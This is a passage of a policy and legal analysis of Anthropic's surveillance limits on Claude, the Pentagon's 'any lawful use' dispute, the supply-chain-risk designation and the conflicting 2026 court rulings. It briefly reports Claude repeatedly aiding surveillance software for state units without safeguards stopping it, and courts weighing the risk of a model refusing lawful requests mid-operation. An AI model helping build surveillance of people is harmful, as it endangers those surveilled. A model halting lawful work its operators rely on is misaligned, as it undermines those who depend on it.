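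The cases also don't show that the law is out of date. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved, and the consultant designed the platform to get around that requirement, so better legislation would not have helped much in that case. The evidence is Anthropic's account of its own product, although the company includes facts that reflect badly on it. In one of the Chinese cases, Claude complied across many sessions without any safeguard blocking it. Claude refused the Iranian units when they openly asked for profiling, but often did not when they asked for surveillance software.

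The bans also didn't always stop the surveillance. The Malian platform runs on local models, so closing the consultant's account ended his development work with Claude but left the platform running. Klein told Sabin that other users had moved to open-source models once Anthropic's safeguards and bans became too much trouble. A ban can make surveillance slower or more expensive, but a government that can run its own model can continue without Claude.

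### Who should draw the line

Even if the law is out of date, it may not be a company's job to make up for it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, welcomes Anthropic's refusal but argues that Congress and the courts should set the limits on surveillance. In its view, people's privacy should not depend on negotiations between the government and a technology company, which might change its mind. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) similarly says that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

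Amodei largely agrees. In an interview that EFF quotes, he said of these limits, "I actually do believe it is Congress's job." But in 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the government from buying personal data in this way, and the Senate blocked it. The bill's failure is weak evidence of a democratic decision to keep the practice legal, since the two chambers disagreed.

The courts have trouble filling the gap. ACLU and CDT describe how the government collected records of nearly every American phone call for almost a decade, under a secret interpretation that stretched a law on records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. When people sue over secret surveillance, the government argues either that they can't show they were targets or that the case would reveal state secrets.

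A supplier's refusal restricts the government much less than a law would. It doesn't forbid the government to do anything, and agencies can use another model or their own staff. Although the democratic objection is a good reason not to rely on Anthropic for protection, it does little to justify making Anthropic take part.

Anthropic also seems to apply its argument unevenly. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, which also captures messages from the Americans they talk to. ACLU and CDT cite reporting that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude on material collected under the act. A model could search those Americans' messages as easily as it could search purchased records. Anthropic could reasonably reply that the two cases differ because Congress has repeatedly authorised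 Section 702.

### Does the argument cover ordinary policing?

Amodei's reasoning supports part of the rule that the contractors encountered. If the FBI or ICE buys location data on thousands of people and wants to use Claude to identify them, all three steps of his argument apply, whether the purpose is intelligence or law enforcement.

Amodei's argument is about surveillance that escapes legal checks, so it does much less to justify the ban on tracking a single suspect under a warrant. In that case a judge has looked at the evidence, the data concern one person, and the law on such requests is long established.

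Other considerations could support the broader ban. The Usage Policy applies in many countries, and an exception for lawful police work would force Anthropic to decide which countries' laws to recognize. The Chinese police unit in the threat report was presumably acting with its government's authority. Anthropic also can't check whether a user has a valid warrant. And mistakes in police work are serious. By the ACLU and CDT's count, US police have wrongly arrested at least 12 people after face recognition software misidentified them.

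These are good reasons for a strict public rule, but weaker reasons for refusing every exception. Anthropic's policy already lets the company tailor a contract to an agency's legal authority, so it could allow an FBI contractor to analyse the records of named suspects under court orders. OpenAI's approval process allows for such an arrangement. Anthropic does not seem to have explained publicly why it has made exceptions for intelligence agencies but not for the police.

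The broader public rule may matter most in immigration enforcement. Wittes notes that no limit in a military contract would stop ICE from using Claude to find and round up migrants. He argues that Anthropic would have to refuse to do business with ICE to prevent that, and he cites press reports that Anthropic has no contracts with the agency. A contractor working for ICE is still bound by the public rule, which forbids using Claude to track even one migrant without consent.

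## The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use, and the court rulings

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a contract term allowing any lawful use. Anthropic insisted on keeping its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, for which it considered Claude too unreliable.

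### Bought location data under each term

Suppose a Pentagon agency buys a month of location records, without names, for every phone in Chicago. An analyst asks Claude to identify each phone's owner from where the phone is at night, then list the places each owner visited.

Under an "any lawful use" standard, the request would be allowed if it is legal, regardless of Anthropic's view. The agency's lawyers would probably say it is legal, as the Defense Intelligence Agency does about the location data it buys. A ban on mass domestic surveillance forbids the request even if every government lawyer considers it legal.

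In most other cases the two terms have the same effect. Both let the analyst look up a single suspect's phone if the law allows it. If Congress required a warrant for bought records, both would forbid searching the whole city's records without one. They differ only over large-scale domestic surveillance that is legal or that the agency believes is legal. That is probably a small part of the Pentagon's work, and each side could reasonably ask why the other would not give way.

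### What Amodei and Michael wrote to each other

Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Constantin reports that the emails became public on 30 June in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes from them in its August ruling.

On surveillance, Amodei repeated his argument that the law has not caught up with AI. Anthropic also worried that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". On 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise.

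That is only partly convincing. A model that collects too much is a technical problem that better training or testing might fix, but the claim that the law is out of date is a political judgment that would apply equally to a model that worked perfectly. Anthropic was more direct in court, where it said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

Michael responded by asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". More trust would not have helped much, because Amodei thought the problem was the law itself, which Michael was offering as the limit.

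By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two limits. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond the usage limits. Still, Michael had a point, because an officer who has to phone a company for an exception during an operation needs its approval, even if the alternative is a flat ban.

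Amodei also offered several times to help move the Pentagon to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

### From the January directive to the removal order

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract through which it buys AI services, making its demand to Anthropic general policy.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national security needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because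 the designation implies that Claude is a danger, while invoking the Act implies that it is indispensable.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude in its payroll office. The government later conceded that no statute allowed that ban.

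Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, relying on two different laws. Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. Michael emailed Amodei that day about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's chronology, dates the order to 6 March.

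Many civilian agencies had already complied with Trump's order. The Treasury ended its use of Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to block Anthropic's tools. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with the company. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they stood.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

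Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, in which it accepted use for all lawful purposes. After criticism, OpenAI said in early March that it had added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses commercially bought personal data.

On a plain reading, this wording would forbid the search of Chicago's phones without relying on the vague word "mass". Its weakness is that it depends on intention, so an agency could say that it was looking for one foreign spy and that everyone else was in the records incidentally. The wording also refers back to existing law, so an agency might argue that it forbids only what the law already forbids.

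Amodei was the harshest critic. According to the district court, he called the protections that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater" in a 27 February memo to his staff, which later leaked. He wrote the memo before OpenAI announced the added wording, and OpenAI, a competitor, had just gained from Anthropic's loss.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws, sections 3252 and 4713. Challenges under section 3252 go to an ordinary federal court, but Congress reserved challenges under section 4713 for the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

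Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco took the first case. She suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about attacks through suppliers, such as malicious code hidden in a component. Lin held that the law is aimed at covert acts, and that a company openly arguing over contract terms is not committing one. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its notices to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the regulations assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence.

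She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memorandum itself listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Other evidence suggested that the security rationale was a pretext:

- Michael finished the memorandum one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.
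- The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, then dropped that claim and argued that a future version might be "poisoned".
- Before the dispute it had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the same two limits were in force.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin answered that the limits had been in place for two years without causing alarm. This is strong evidence but not conclusive, because the Pentagon made any lawful use its general policy only in January, and a term it once tolerated might have become a real obstacle. But the January policy can't explain the breadth of the response. A refused contract term is a reason to buy from another company, but it is hard to see why it would require banning Claude from agencies with no role in national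 security.

Lin also found a due process violation, because the government did not give Anthropic a chance to respond before acting and showed no urgency that would justify not doing so. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Washington court was less sympathetic to Anthropic. On 8 April it declined to suspend the section 4713 exclusion, weighing harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

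Section 4713, from 2018, has a wider definition that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding such a risk. He cited the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. He also cited a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

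Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. This is a reasonable worry for a military, even given Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot access a deployed model, because a model's training can cause it to refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic intervening.

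But the worry has little to do with the contract's limit on surveillance, because deleting that limit would not make Claude refuse less. The government told Lin that its concern about secret changes to the model existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". A supplier so determined to keep its limits may be more likely to train them into the next version, as the majority could argue, but the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and Anthropic stated its limits openly.

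The evidence of refusals also looks weaker in Lin's account. In her court, the government repeatedly cited the CDC incident, which did not involve Claude Gov. An Anthropic executive had questioned the overseas operation, but Amodei confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. On due process, it held that Anthropic got prompt notice and then a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. Section 4713 normally requires notice before an exclusion, but allows a delay for urgent national security reasons.

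Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statutory definition. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic "did" fall within it, but this must be a slip for "did not", since otherwise she would have agreed with the majority. Under her position, the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not use this law to shut Anthropic out.

Outside criticism has also focused on the definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats. In practice, if an unpredictable model and a stubborn supplier are enough to meet the definition, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI company that argues over terms. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports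 that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That description fits every large AI model, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

### Why the rulings differ

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 (2010), for the Pentagon | Section 4713 (2018), for federal agencies generally |
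| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the court reviewed | The designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Too late, with no urgency to excuse it | Prompt, with a fair chance to respond |
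| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

The first three rows explain part of the disagreement. A company that is not an adversary can still be "any person". Trump's ban and the order to contractors were also much harder to defend than an exclusion from military systems.

The courts disagreed about whether the motive was retaliation or a procurement dispute. The statutes cannot explain that disagreement, since both courts were looking at the same officials in the same week. Lin's view is more convincing, mainly because Michael's memorandum lists Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason. The majority is right that Anthropic's refusal also mattered, since Hegseth had threatened the designation over it.

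The majority's view on notice fits poorly with another decision by the same appeals court. In August, in a case about the Chinese company Hesai, the court had required the government to give notice before labelling a company a security risk, unless the government could show a particular need to act quickly. Lin relied on that decision.

Neither court decided whether a supplier is justified in limiting surveillance. Lin protected Anthropic's right to argue for its limit without punishment, but did not object to the Pentagon buying from a company that has no such limit. The appeals court majority left it to the President and the defence secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). That settles who decides for the government, but it doesn't make the limit a bad one. Neither ruling settled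 whether an agency may lawfully use an AI model to process purchased records of a whole city.

### The position in December 2026

Both rulings stand. The section 4713 exclusion remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. Under Lin's ruling, civilian agencies may use Claude again but are not required to, and military contractors may use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

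On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argued that the majority's reading gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would take the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the conflict with Lin's ruling gives the full court another reason to rehear the case.

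The government appealed Lin's March order in the San Francisco case, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The D.C. Circuit has now ruled, so the reason for the pause no longer applies. The two sides do not appear to have settled.

It is hard to say which agencies still use Claude. Besides the National Security Agency's use of Mythos, news reports that Lin cites described NASA deploying the model and the White House budget office preparing rules so that other agencies could follow. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so if it still uses Mythos, one of the country's main surveillance agencies depends on a supplier that its own department has formally declared a risk.
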